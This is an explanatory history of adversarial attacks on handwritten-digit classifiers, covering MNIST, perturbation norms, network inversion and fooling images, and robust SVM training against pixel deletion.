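# Early evidence that small changes to handwritten digits fool neural classifiers

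## How digit classifiers work and how a small change to an image is measured

A handwritten digit classifier is a program that assigns an image of a single digit to one of ten classes, 0 to 9. In the late 1980s engineers began to build these programs from neural networks, models that learn their settings from labelled examples, because post offices and banks wanted machines to read zip codes and cheques. By 1998 the best of them misread fewer than one in a hundred images they had not been trained on. Later work showed that such classifiers can fail on an image that differs only slightly from one they classify correctly, if someone chooses the difference to mislead them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for the altered image, though related experiments on digit networks go back to 1989.

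Handwritten digits were a natural choice for early tests because the images are small, the ink stands out from the background, there are only ten possible answers, and anyone can see whether an altered 3 is still a 3.

### An image as 784 numbers

Most of the experiments use MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes how it was built from two collections held by the US standards institute, NIST, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. The employees wrote much more neatly, and NIST had meant their digits for training and the students' for testing. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two so that results would not depend on that choice. Nobody whose digits are in the training set contributed to the test set, as LeCun, Cortes and Burges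 note in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*. A test score therefore measures how well a classifier recognizes digits written by new people, but those people come from the same two groups, and their digits went through the same processing.

That processing shrank or enlarged each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box, then placed the digit's centre of mass at the centre of a 28-by-28 field. The originals were pure black and white, but the resizing introduced greys at the edges of strokes. The files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 (no ink) to 255 (full ink). Dividing by 255 puts every pixel between 0 and 1, the scale on which researchers usually report attacks. This makes an MNIST image a list of 784 numbers, most of them close to 0 or 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the images as essentially binary, with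 each pixel roughly either "ink" or "no ink".

### From pixels to a class and a confidence

The simplest model is a linear classifier. For each of the ten classes, it has 784 weights, one per pixel, and a constant called the bias, which makes 7,850 adjustable numbers in all. To score a class, it multiplies each pixel by that class's weight for the pixel, then adds up the products and the bias. It picks the class with the highest score. A weight is positive where ink is evidence for the class and negative where ink is evidence against it. LeCun and colleagues measured a test error of 12% for a model of this type.

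To turn ten scores into probabilities, many classifiers apply the softmax function. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all ten:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉)),

where zₖ is the score of class k. Suppose an image of a 3 gets a score of 5 for "3", a score of 3 for "8" and 0 for everything else. Softmax gives "3" a probability of 0.84 and "8" a probability of 0.11. The classifier answers "3", and 0.84 is its confidence. The ten probabilities always add up to 1, even when the image shows no digit at all. A linear classifier with softmax on top goes by the name of softmax regression.

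A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the widest possible margin, placing the boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples on either side. For ten digits, engineers train several SVMs and compare their scores, which are not probabilities. A linear SVM scores an image by a weighted sum, as above, and differs only in how training sets the weights. Other SVMs draw curved boundaries. A polynomial SVM multiplies the new image pixel by pixel with selected training images (the "support vectors"), sums each set of products, raises each sum to a fixed power and adds the results using learned weights. LeCun and colleagues list an error of 1.4% for a standard SVM. They found this remarkable because the method does not use the fact that its input is a picture, and would do just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way.

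An RBF network works by closeness to stored examples or averages. In the shallow version that Goodfellow and colleagues discuss, the probability that the image x belongs to a class is

p = exp((x − μ)ᵀβ(x − μ)),

where μ is the stored centre and β is a matrix that makes the exponent negative everywhere except at the centre. At μ the probability is 1, and it falls towards 0 as the image moves away in any direction. A linear score behaves quite differently, since it keeps growing for as long as the image keeps moving along the weights. The RBF network of 1998 was a little more elaborate, with 100 centres for each digit and a linear classifier on top of the thousand responses. Its error was 3.6%.

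A multilayer network puts one or more hidden layers between the pixels and the scores. Each unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels and passes it through a squashing function, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, which flattens out for very large and very small sums. The next layer takes those outputs as its input. Without the squashing function, the layers would amount to a single weighted sum, and the network could do no more than a linear classifier. In 1998, a network with 300 hidden units had an error of 4.7%, and one with two hidden layers of 300 and 100 units had an error of 3.05%. Training methods later improved, and Szegedy and colleagues got 1.64% from a network with two hidden layers of only 100 units each. Convolutional networks do better on images. Their early layers apply one small set of weights, covering a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, at every position in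 the image, so a stroke ending produces the same response wherever it falls. LeNet-5, the convolutional network of the 1998 paper, had an error of 0.95%, or 0.8% when the training set also included randomly shifted, stretched and slanted copies of the digits.

### One calculation for training and for attack

Training requires a measure, called the loss, of how wrong the classifier is on a given image. With softmax, the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.17 if the image is a 3 and about 2.2 if it is an 8.

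Training then asks, for every weight, how the loss would change if the weight rose by a tiny amount. The list of answers is the gradient for the weights. Moving each weight a small step against its entry lowers the loss, and training repeats this over many images. But the loss depends on the pixels as well as the weights, and the same question makes sense for a pixel. For softmax regression both answers are short. Let eₖ be the error in class k: its probability minus 1 if k is the correct class, and simply its probability if it is not. Let xᵢ be pixel i, and wₖᵢ the weight that links it to class k. Then

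- the gradient for the weight wₖᵢ is eₖ × xᵢ;
- the gradient for the pixel xᵢ is the sum, over all ten classes, of eₖ × wₖᵢ.

For the 3 in the example, the error is −0.16 for "3" and 0.11 for "8". Adding ink to a pixel that counts against "3" and in favour of "8" therefore raises the loss. The 784 entries, one per pixel, form the input gradient, the direction in pixel space in which the loss rises fastest.

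A network with hidden layers needs a longer calculation, which backpropagation carries out layer by layer, starting from the loss and working backwards. At each layer, it uses the gradient for the layer's outputs to compute the gradients for the layer's weights and inputs. Those inputs are the outputs of the layer below, so the process repeats down to the first layer, whose inputs are the pixels. Training doesn't need the gradient for the pixels, and a program can skip it. But the software framework that LeCun and colleagues set out treats weights, inputs and intermediate values alike, and one backward pass can supply gradients for any of them. The same procedure used in training could therefore supply the pixel gradient, which became the central tool of the later attacks.

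Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, put the two uses side by side. Training holds the images fixed and looks for weights that make the loss small. An attack holds the weights fixed and looks for a perturbation, a set of changes to the pixels, that makes the loss large:

- training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over the weights θ;
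- attack: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over the permitted perturbations δ.

Here x is the image and y is its correct label. The gradient is strictly valid only for tiny changes, so if the model is strongly curved, an attacker may have to take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### How large is a small change?

The word "permitted" carries most of the weight in that second line. With no limit, an attacker could replace a 3 by a perfect 8, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Researchers therefore set a budget, usually written ε (epsilon): the largest perturbation they allow, in a stated norm. A norm condenses the 784 pixel changes into one number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a perturbation v with entries v₁ to v₇₈₄:

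‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |v₇₈₄|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the L1 or L2 norm. As p grows without limit, the norm approaches the largest absolute entry, which is the L-infinity norm. L0 counts the changed pixels. It is not strictly a norm, but the literature treats it as one.

Suppose an attacker changes 10 pixels by 0.5 each, half the distance from white to black. The table compares this with a faint change of 0.05 to every pixel.

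| Measure | What it computes | 10 pixels changed by 0.5 | All 784 pixels changed by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed pixels | 10 | 784 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 5 | 39.2 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Root-mean-square distortion | L2 divided by √784 = 28 | 0.056 | 0.05 |

The two perturbations are about the same size in L2, but the spread-out one is a tenth as large in L-infinity and nearly eight times larger in L1. A claim that a classifier withstands "small" changes therefore means little unless it specifies the norm.

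The last row needs care because papers use "root-mean-square" in two ways. Szegedy and colleagues reported root-mean-square distortion, which averages the squared changes over all 784 pixels before taking the root. Carlini and Wagner use the term loosely to mean L2 distance, which involves no averaging. On MNIST, the L2 distance is 28 times the root-mean-square distortion, so a distortion of 0.06 and an L2 distance of 1.7 describe perturbations of the same size.

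None of these measures matches human vision very well, as Carlini and Wagner concede. Moving a digit one pixel to the left changes pixels along the edges of its strokes, so the norm is sizeable even though a reader would hardly notice the move. Digit researchers had met this problem long before anyone used norms for attacks. In the 1998 comparison, a classifier that finds the nearest training images by L2 distance had an error of 5.0%. When the measure of distance ignored small shifts, rotations and changes of stroke thickness, the error fell to 1.1%, on images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. Norms remain in use because they are exact and easy to compute, and because a very small norm guarantees that little in the picture has changed, although a change that is hard to see can still have a large norm.

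### What counted as reliable, 1988 to 1998

In *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, presented in 1988, Denker, Gardner and colleagues worked with about 10,000 digits from envelopes that had passed through the Buffalo post office. Rejecting a digit costs the Post Office money because it must find the destination by other means, but misreading one costs much more because the letter goes to the wrong place. The designers therefore made the system reject a digit when its two strongest outputs were too close. With no rejections, the system got about 6% of digits wrong. When it rejected 14%, it got 1% of the rest wrong.

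Digit classifiers came to be judged usually by their error rate and the share of images they rejected. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, wrote that users care less about raw error than about how many images must be rejected to reach a given accuracy. Their network had to reject 9% of handwritten digits to bring the error down to 1%. That figure is slightly optimistic because they chose the rejection thresholds using results on the test set. About half of the network's mistakes came from digits that had been cut out badly, and another quarter from wrong labels in the data. Some of the remaining images were ambiguous even to people, and in a few cases the network was wrong "for no discernible reason".

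Results on bank cheques were similar. *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits* (Martin and Pittman, 1989) reported a 4% error rate on cheque digits with no rejections, while a person who sorted the same cut-out images had a 3.4% error rate. This suggests that the classifier was already close to the lowest error rate the images allowed.

By 1998 the standard came from the customer. A bank considered an automatic cheque reader worth buying if it read half the cheques with under 1% error and passed the rest to human operators. The system that LeCun and colleagues built around LeNet-5 read 82% of 646 business cheques correctly, rejected 17% and got 1% wrong. (Those cheques were machine-printed, so the figures describe the whole system more than its skill with handwriting.)

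The 1998 team also tested robustness to the kinds of distortion that mattered for scanned paper. They estimated that LeNet-5 could handle changes of scale up to a factor of two and rotations up to 30 degrees. They also trained a version on digits in which each pixel had a 10% chance of being inverted, and showed that it could read extremely noisy characters. Inverting a tenth of the pixels in an MNIST image produces an L2 distance of nearly 9, more than five times that of the ten-pixel example in the table.

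All of these tests use images likely to occur in practice, with new writers, stray marks or random noise. An error rate is an average over such images, so it doesn't show whether a classifier will correctly read a particular image that no pen or scanner would be likely to produce, even one nearly identical to a digit it reads correctly. Few people thought this gap important, because a network that can read a 3 through heavy random noise ought to read the same 3 after a change too faint to notice. Szegedy and colleagues described the assumption this way: around any training image, there should be some small radius within which every altered image still gets a high probability of the correct class. Goodfellow and colleagues supported it by arguing that an 8-bit image discards all differences below 1/255 of the full range, so where classes are well separated, no sensible classifier should change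 its answer because of differences smaller than that. The later experiments tested whether digit classifiers correctly read every image that is very close to one they already read correctly.

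## Confident answers to images that are not digits, 1989 to 2014

A machine that reads zip codes must first cut each one into separate digits, and a bad cut can leave half a digit or two halves joined together. Smudges and stray lines also reach the classifier. Researchers call an image that belongs to none of the classes a rubbish input. Vasconcelos (1995), in *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, describes the "dog-paw test" that Smieja and Mühlenbein had proposed three years earlier, in which a dog puts its paw on an unattended tablet for handwritten digits. The system should reject the mark, but a classifier with ten outputs has none for "not a digit", so it can reject the paw print only if its confidence is low.

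The zip code readers of the late 1980s rejected an image when the two strongest outputs were too close. This rule handles ambiguous digits, such as one that could be a 4 or a 9. To study whether it also catches images that look like no digit at all, the first researchers to examine the question in detail ran gradient descent on the pixels.

### Running a network backwards

The technique is called network inversion. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, described an algorithm that follows the input gradient to an input that produces a chosen output. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the method for any multilayer network with continuous outputs and proposed it as a way to test a network's reliability. For a digit network, it works like this:

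1. Train the network, then fix its weights.
2. Choose a target output, for example 1 for "8" and 0 for the other nine digits.
3. Fill the input with a starting image, such as random black and white pixels.
4. Compute the ten outputs and the squared error, E = (t₀ − o₀)² + … + (t₉ − o₉)², where tₖ is the target for class k and oₖ is the actual output.
5. Use backpropagation to find how E depends on each pixel, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers E.
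6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until E falls below a chosen limit.

Without a constraint, step 5 could push a pixel below "no ink" or above "full ink". To prevent this, Vasconcelos writes each pixel as a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and applies the step to u, which can take any value while a stays between 0 and 1. The gradient with respect to u is the gradient with respect to a multiplied by a(1 − a), so a pixel's value changes more slowly as it approaches either limit.

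The network has hundreds of input pixels and only ten outputs, so many images give the same answer. Linden and Kindermann noted that the result of inversion depends on the starting image, which is why inversion is useful as a test. If every starting image led to a recognisable 8, that would be good evidence that the network gives a high output for "8" only to 8s.

Vasconcelos credits Linden and Kindermann's 1989 paper with showing that a multilayer network can classify completely random patterns as confidently as the best examples of a class. Their follow-up paper, *Inversion of neural networks by gradient descent* (Kindermann and Linden, 1990), used digit recognition as its example. According to *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025), the 1990 paper found that the networks generalised well to digits they had not been trained on, but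 often failed to reject counterexamples such as random patterns.

Vasconcelos repeated the experiment with characters from postcodes on British mail, each an image of 16 by 24 pixels. Inverting a network trained on machine-printed digits gave badly deformed shapes for all ten classes. Training on handwritten digits, which vary more, did not fix this. Vasconcelos also tried coding blank pixels as −1 instead of 0, reasoning that zeros contribute nothing to the weight changes and so waste information about where ink is absent. The inverted images looked no better.

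### Why the regions are open

Vasconcelos traced the problem to the shape of the regions a network assigns to each class. Each hidden unit responds to a weighted sum, so it splits the space of images in two along a flat boundary. Training reduces the error on the training images by moving these boundaries between the classes. Placing a boundary on the far side of a class, where there are no training images, does not reduce this error, so the region for "8" can extend outwards without limit.

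Vasconcelos trained a network on two clusters of points in a plane, then tested it on a grid of points covering the whole area. The network rejected a point unless one output exceeded the other by 0.65. Even with this strict rule, it accepted nearly every point, including those furthest from both clusters, and rejected only a strip between the clusters. The result was similar with nine clusters.

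A linear classifier turns an image's 784 pixels into ten scores, so there are at least 774 independent directions in which the image can change without altering any score. If pixels could take any value, someone could add a pattern along one of these directions to an image of a 3 until the 3 was no longer visible, and the classifier would still answer "3" with exactly the same confidence.

Random patterns are an artificial test, so Vasconcelos also tried handwritten letters. A network with 80 hidden units, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, classified 92% of 2,000 new digits correctly when it rejected nothing. When Vasconcelos required the strongest output to exceed the others by 0.45, the network rejected 46% of 7,800 letters, but the share of digits it classified correctly fell to 80.8%. Some errors on letters are unavoidable, since nobody can tell an O from a 0 without context. An X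 is easier to tell from a digit, yet with a margin of 0.25 the network accepted 208 of 300 Xs, mostly as 1s.

### Training with rubbish

Linden and Kindermann also suggested a remedy, which later authors called negative training: show the network random patterns during training and teach it to reject them. The designer can add an eleventh output for rubbish, or train all ten outputs to stay low on it. Bromley and Denker (1993), in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, applied the same method. (Denker had worked on the zip code reader of 1988.)

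Inversion can supply the negative examples. Linden (1992) gave a short history of the technique in *Re: Network Inversion*, an August 1992 reply to a request for papers on the Usenet group comp.ai.neural-nets. According to Linden, inversion makes it easy to generate counterexamples, and these lie very near the boundaries between classes. If a person labels them correctly and adds them to the training set, the boundaries move. This is close to the later idea of adversarial training, except that a person supplies the labels.

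Linden gave no measurements, but the claim about boundaries is plausible because inversion stops soon after the output reaches its target. The counterexamples could still have been far from any digit. The boundaries run through the whole space of images, most of which look like static, so an inversion that starts from a random pattern can cross one without passing near any handwriting.

Vasconcelos tested negative training on the letters and found that it helped, but not consistently. At five of the six margins, the retrained network rejected between 5 and 16 percentage points more letters than the standard one. At the largest margin it rejected slightly fewer. It also read fewer digits correctly at most margins, so comparing the two networks at the same margin overstates its advantage. At the settings where each network read between 79% and 82% of digits correctly, the standard one rejected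 46% to 48% of letters and the retrained one 48% to 56%. These were the best results Vasconcelos obtained with the method.

Vasconcelos argued that this was because negative examples close off a region only where they lie. In two dimensions, a ring of negative points around the clusters produced closed regions. With real images, nobody knows in advance which non-digit images will appear, and the space of possible images is far too large to surround each class with examples.

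Lee (1991), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition Using K Nearest-Neighbor, Radial-Basis Function, and Backpropagation Neural Networks*, compared three classifiers on a large set of digits: a multilayer network trained by backpropagation, a radial-basis function (RBF) network, and a method that looks up the most similar training images. All three had similarly low error rates. The backpropagation network was the best overall on memory and speed, but it could give "false positive" answers when the input was not a digit. The RBF network needed more memory and took longer to classify an image, but its confidence was a better guide to which images to reject. Comparing only test errors would not have shown this advantage.

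### Fooling images

These networks were small, and Vasconcelos's had learned from only 1,000 handwritten digits, but a better network trained on more data had the same problem. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) found that a version of LeNet trained on MNIST, with an error of 0.94%, also gave confident answers to images that were not digits.

They used an evolutionary search instead of the gradient. For each of the ten digits, the search keeps the image that the classifier has so far labeled as that digit with the highest confidence. It repeatedly copies one of these images, changes the copy at random, and keeps the result if it gets higher confidence for any digit than the image stored for that digit. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights.

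In one version, each image began as random grey values from 0 to 255, and the search changed pixels independently. In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced images that the network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. These images looked like television static. In the other version, a small formula computed each pixel's brightness from its position, which favours regular patterns such as stripes and symmetrical shapes. The team had hoped this encoding would produce recognisable digits, because people had used it to breed recognisable pictures. The images were again unrecognisable and classified with 99.99% confidence, but they hinted at what the network responds to. Images classified as 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those classified as 2 often had a horizontal bar in the lower half.

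Some of these fooling images also fooled a second network. Nguyen and colleagues trained two MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting weights and evolved 300 patterned images for each. On average, the two networks gave the same answer for 46% of the images, and for 27% of the images both gave that answer with at least 99% confidence.

### Plain noise

Goodfellow and colleagues responded within weeks, in an appendix to their paper, that such an elaborate search was unnecessary. They generated 10,000 images of noise, drawing each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They gave these images to several MNIST classifiers, including a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

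| Classifier | Noise images with a probability above 0.5 for some digit | Average confidence on those images |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with ten separate sigmoid outputs | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | none |

Softmax regression has no hidden layers, so depth can't be the cause, although the deeper model did worse. The second row suggests that softmax accounts for part of the problem. Ten separate sigmoids can all be close to 0, but softmax outputs can't, because they must add up to 1. Softmax also depends only on the gaps between scores. In the earlier example of a 3, doubling every score would double those gaps and raise the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98, even if the scores doubled only because the image moved further from all the training digits.

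The noise makes the failure more likely. About half of its pixels are below the value for no ink, and another sixth are above the value for full ink. Each noise image has an L2 length of about 28, the same as an image filled with solid ink, and a linear score tends to grow with length. No scanner could produce these images, so 98.35% isn't an estimate of how often static in the normal pixel range would get a confident answer. The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues did stay in that range, so confident answers are possible there, but the search had selected those images for confident answers, so they don't show how often such answers occur.

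Noise also gives no control over which class the network chooses. The maxout network classified 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. To get a chosen class, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adding to the noise one gradient step that raises the probability of that class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this succeeded in 75.3% of attempts, averaged over ten classes. They thought that the stripes and bars in the evolved images came from the encoding, and that the classifier's errors did not depend on them.

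Both groups also tried training with rubbish images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on noise until it made no errors on new noise and classified digits as well as before. A single gradient-sign step, which changes every pixel of a noise image by the same small amount, up or down according to the gradient, could still produce a confident answer. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class containing 6,000 of their patterned images, retrained LeNet, and ran the search again. It found new images that the retrained network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. They repeated the process, and the search still succeeded on the fifteenth network, by which time the rubbish class made up a quarter of the training set.

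For a network trained on photographs, by contrast, one round of retraining cut the median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a network can more easily tell computer-made patterns from photographs than from digits. If so, the simplicity of MNIST digits makes fooling images harder to reject, even though it makes the digits themselves easy to classify.

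### The same failure in 2025 and 2026

Newer classifiers still have this problem. Suhail and Sethi trained a second network, called a generator, to produce images that a fixed classifier assigns to a chosen class with a probability near 1. The training loss also penalises images that are too similar to one another. For a convolutional MNIST network, the generator produced what they call confidently classified counterfeits for all ten digits. The network classified these images with almost perfect confidence, although they bore little resemblance to the training data. The paper shows examples but gives no success rate, so it establishes that such images exist but not how common they are.

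Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Neural Networks*, returned to inversion with two better numerical methods. The first works backwards through the layers and adds random patterns along the directions that each layer ignores. With one layer, the images still looked a little like digits, but with two or six layers they looked random. The second method starts from a random image and solves for one that gives the desired output, in at most 30 steps. The team tested it on two transformers, a newer type of network, that classified 95.7% and 99.8% of MNIST validation images correctly. For each digit, it found random-looking images that the transformers classified as that digit with a probability of at least 0.9. The more accurate transformer's images looked more random.

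### Far from a digit and close to one

Nguyen and colleagues drew a diagram to distinguish their result from that of Szegedy and colleagues. An adversarial example starts from a real image and crosses a nearby decision boundary. The original digit is still the correct answer, and the attacker must keep the change within a set limit. A fooling image lies deep inside a class's region, far from any boundary and from every training image. No digit is correct for it, so the classifier should report low confidence or reject it. A limit on the change has no meaning here because there is no original image to measure from.

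Both failures arise because training rewards correct answers only on the training images, so the classifier's behaviour on other images depends on the model's structure. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that linearity links the two failures. If a score changes at a steady rate along some direction, hundreds of tiny pixel changes can add up to a large effect on the score of a slightly altered digit, and moving much further in the same direction gives an extreme score to an unrecognisable image. The RBF network's result on noise fits this account, as does the low confidence of its mistakes on slightly altered digits.

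Nguyen and colleagues put more weight on the fact that these classifiers learn only the probability of each class given an image. A model that also learned the probability of the image itself could lower its confidence on static. This would help with images that are not digits, but it is not clear that it would help with a slightly altered digit, which is almost as probable as the original under any measure that changes smoothly.

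The same difficulty affects any filter that compares an input with the training data. Vasconcelos proposed placing "guard units" alongside the network, each of which stores a composite of one class's training images and rejects inputs that don't resemble it closely enough. A guard unit for "3" could reject a paw print or static, but it would be unlikely to reject a real 3 with a faint change to each pixel, because that image resembles the composite about as closely as the original does.

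## Deleting the most damaging pixels, 2006

Network inversion searches for images that no reader would call a digit. The opposite approach is to damage a real digit that the classifier reads correctly. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) studied one simple kind of damage, erasing pixels. A classifier that relies heavily on a few inputs will do badly once those inputs disappear, and they considered both ordinary faults and opponents as causes. A few pixels of a camera may die after engineers have trained a face recognition system on its pictures, and spammers stop using words that give them away.

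Globerson and Roweis trained a classifier for the worst case, in which an opponent who knows its weights chooses which pixels to erase. They did not assume that pixels disappear at random, because that assumption may be wrong.

### The game

Each classifier is a linear SVM that separates two digits, for example 7s from 9s. Let the label y be +1 for a 7 and −1 for a 9. The SVM gives an image x the score w·x + b, the weighted sum of its pixels plus the bias. It classifies the image as a 7 if the score is positive and as a 9 if negative. The margin on an image is y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classification is correct.

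Ordinary SVM training penalises each image by its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which falls to zero once the margin reaches 1. It picks the weights that minimise

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the hinge losses),

where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the weights and the constant C sets the balance between small weights and small losses.

In the game, the learner picks the weights and the opponent then sets up to K pixels of each training image to zero. The opponent can choose different pixels in every image. This is an L0 budget of K, with the further restriction that the attacker can only remove ink. The worst-case hinge loss is the largest loss the opponent can cause:

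h(w, x, y) = max over α of max(0, 1 − y(w·(x ∘ (1 − α)) + b)).

Here α is a list of 784 zeros and ones whose K ones mark the deleted pixels, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

There are more than 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 50 pixels out of 784, so the opponent can't try them all. A linear score makes this unnecessary. Pixel j adds y × wⱼ × xⱼ to the margin, whatever the other pixels are, and deleting it lowers the margin by exactly that amount. The most damaging choice is therefore to sort the pixels by their contribution and delete the K largest. If s is the sum of those K contributions, then

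h(w, x, y) = max(0, 1 − margin + s).

Suppose an image of a 7 has only five pixels, and the bias is zero.

| Pixel | Ink | Weight | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| D | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| E | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The margin is 1.6, so the answer is right and the hinge loss is zero. Pixel E has the largest weight, but it is already blank, so deleting it does nothing. Deleting D would raise the margin, because ink there counts as evidence for a 9. With K = 1 the opponent deletes A, and the margin falls to 0.7. With K = 2 it deletes A and B, and the margin falls to 0.1. With K = 3 it deletes A, B and C, the margin falls to −0.4 and the classifier outputs "9". Of the ten ways to delete three of the five pixels, this is the only one that makes the answer wrong.

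The best defence is to spread the evidence across many pixels. If sixteen pixels contributed 0.1 each, the margin would again be 1.6, but deleting any three would only reduce it to 1.3.

### Solving it

To train the robust classifier, Globerson and Roweis replaced the hinge loss with h and minimised the same total. The loss for any fixed set of deletions is convex in the weights, and the largest of several convex functions is also convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. They rewrote the problem as a quadratic program, which commercial software can solve, but this version needs a variable for every pixel of every training image. It was practical for about a thousand images of about a thousand pixels. In *Convex Learning with Invariances*, Teo, Globerson and colleagues estimated that the whole of MNIST would need around ten million variables, which they judged impractical.

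Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis describe a faster method in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008). In each round, the program finds the worst deletions for the current weights, then computes the slope of the loss as if training an ordinary SVM on the damaged images. Later researchers trained neural networks to resist small changes in much the same way.

Teo and colleagues also extended the game beyond deletion by letting the opponent use any set of transformations, provided a program can find the worst one for each image. For digits, they used 20 small shifts, rotations, changes of scale and shears. With 10 to 50 training images per digit, the resulting SVM made clearly fewer errors on the standard MNIST test set than one trained without the transformations.

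### The digit experiment

Globerson and Roweis tested pixel deletion on the twelve pairs of MNIST digits for which an ordinary SVM had an error above 5%: 2 with 3, 6, 7 and 8; 3 with 5 and 8; 4 with 7 and 9; 5 with 6 and 8; 7 with 9; and 8 with 9. For each pair, they trained on only 50 undamaged images per digit because a classifier with little data is more likely to put too much weight on pixels that happen to separate the training images.

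They then deleted 0, 25, 50, 75, 100, 125 or 150 pixels from each of 300 test images, and repeated the whole experiment with 20 random subsets of the data. The larger deletions were severe because much of a digit's 20-by-20 pixel box is blank, so 150 pixels can be most of the ink.

The results appear as a graph, with error rates on a scale from roughly 10% to 40%. (Guessing between two digits would give 50%.) As more pixels were deleted, the robust SVM's error rose more slowly than the ordinary SVM's. Globerson and Roweis tuned both classifiers on 200 further images with the same number of deletions as the test images, a sample that an engineer preparing for unknown faults would not have.

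Tuning also set K, the number of deletions the robust SVM was trained to withstand. The best K increased with the number of pixels deleted at test, but only from about 10 to 20. For 4s and 7s with 50 pixels deleted, performance improved up to K = 25. These values are low because the test deleted pixels at random, and 50 random deletions usually do much less damage than the 50 worst ones.

The worst-case attack was therefore used only in training. The graph shows that training against this attack helps against random faults, but it doesn't show either classifier's error rate when someone chooses the pixels to cause a mistake.

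In *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* (2015), Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared several linear classifiers on all ten MNIST digits, with random pixels set to zero at test. Their own method, which minimised the average loss over random deletions instead of the largest loss, made fewer errors than both the ordinary SVM and the 2006 worst-case method whenever more than 10% of the pixels were missing.

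### A 9 that resembles a 7

Globerson and Roweis published three examples of digits with 50 pixels deleted by the opponent. The deletions made a 5 look like a 3, an 8 like a 5, and a 9 like a 7. Erasing ink is enough because an 8 contains most of the strokes of a 5, and a 9 without the left side of its loop is close to a 7.

The examples suggest that the linear SVM relied on some of the same strokes that people use to tell the digits apart. In the adversarial examples of later work, a person still sees the original digit, but if deleting 50 pixels turns a 9 into something like a 7, the answer "7" is hardly a mistake. The change is also large by the standards of those later attacks, since deleting 50 fully inked pixels gives an L2 distance of about 7.1, more than four times that of changing ten pixels by half the intensity range.

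The three images are illustrations, and the paper doesn't report how often the opponent changed the classifier's answer. The pixels were also chosen using the robust SVM's weights, so the images don't show which strokes the opponent would have deleted against an ordinary SVM. In 2013, another group again used the task of distinguishing pairs of MNIST digits and attacked the trained classifier directly.

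### An opponent at test time

Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, noticed that the earlier work had described a game against an opponent but tested its classifiers with random deletions. They first repeated the random protocol on 4s and 7s to compare their method with the published results, and it had lower error than both earlier classifiers. They then ran experiments in which an opponent deleted the most valuable pixels of each test image.

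Dekel and Shamir's method differed mainly in capping the largest weight, an L-infinity limit. To reach a large margin under this cap, the classifier must use many pixels, which makes it dense. Ordinary SVM training penalises the sum of the squared weights, which allows one large weight as long as the others are small. Some other methods penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero and gives a sparse classifier, one that uses only a few pixels.

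The advantage comes from the cap, C, on the absolute value of each weight. If no pixel value exceeds 1, each pixel contributes at most C to the margin, so deleting K pixels lowers the margin by at most K × C. A sparse classifier may have the same margin on the undamaged image, but it can lose most of it after a few deletions.

Dekel and Shamir demonstrated the difference with artificial data. They generated 1,000 examples with 20 features and flipped each label with probability 0.2, so that those features could predict at best about 80% of the labels. They then added two more features, both exact copies of the label. An ordinary SVM put almost all its weight on the two copies. Deleting one copy at test time left its error at zero, but deleting both raised it to 47.7%, close to guessing. With both deleted, the dense classifier had an error of only 22%. This example favours the dense method,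 since real data seldom contains two exact copies of the label, and Dekel and Shamir had marked the copies as especially valuable when they set up training. But it shows that an SVM with perfect test results may be ignoring almost all the useful information in its input.

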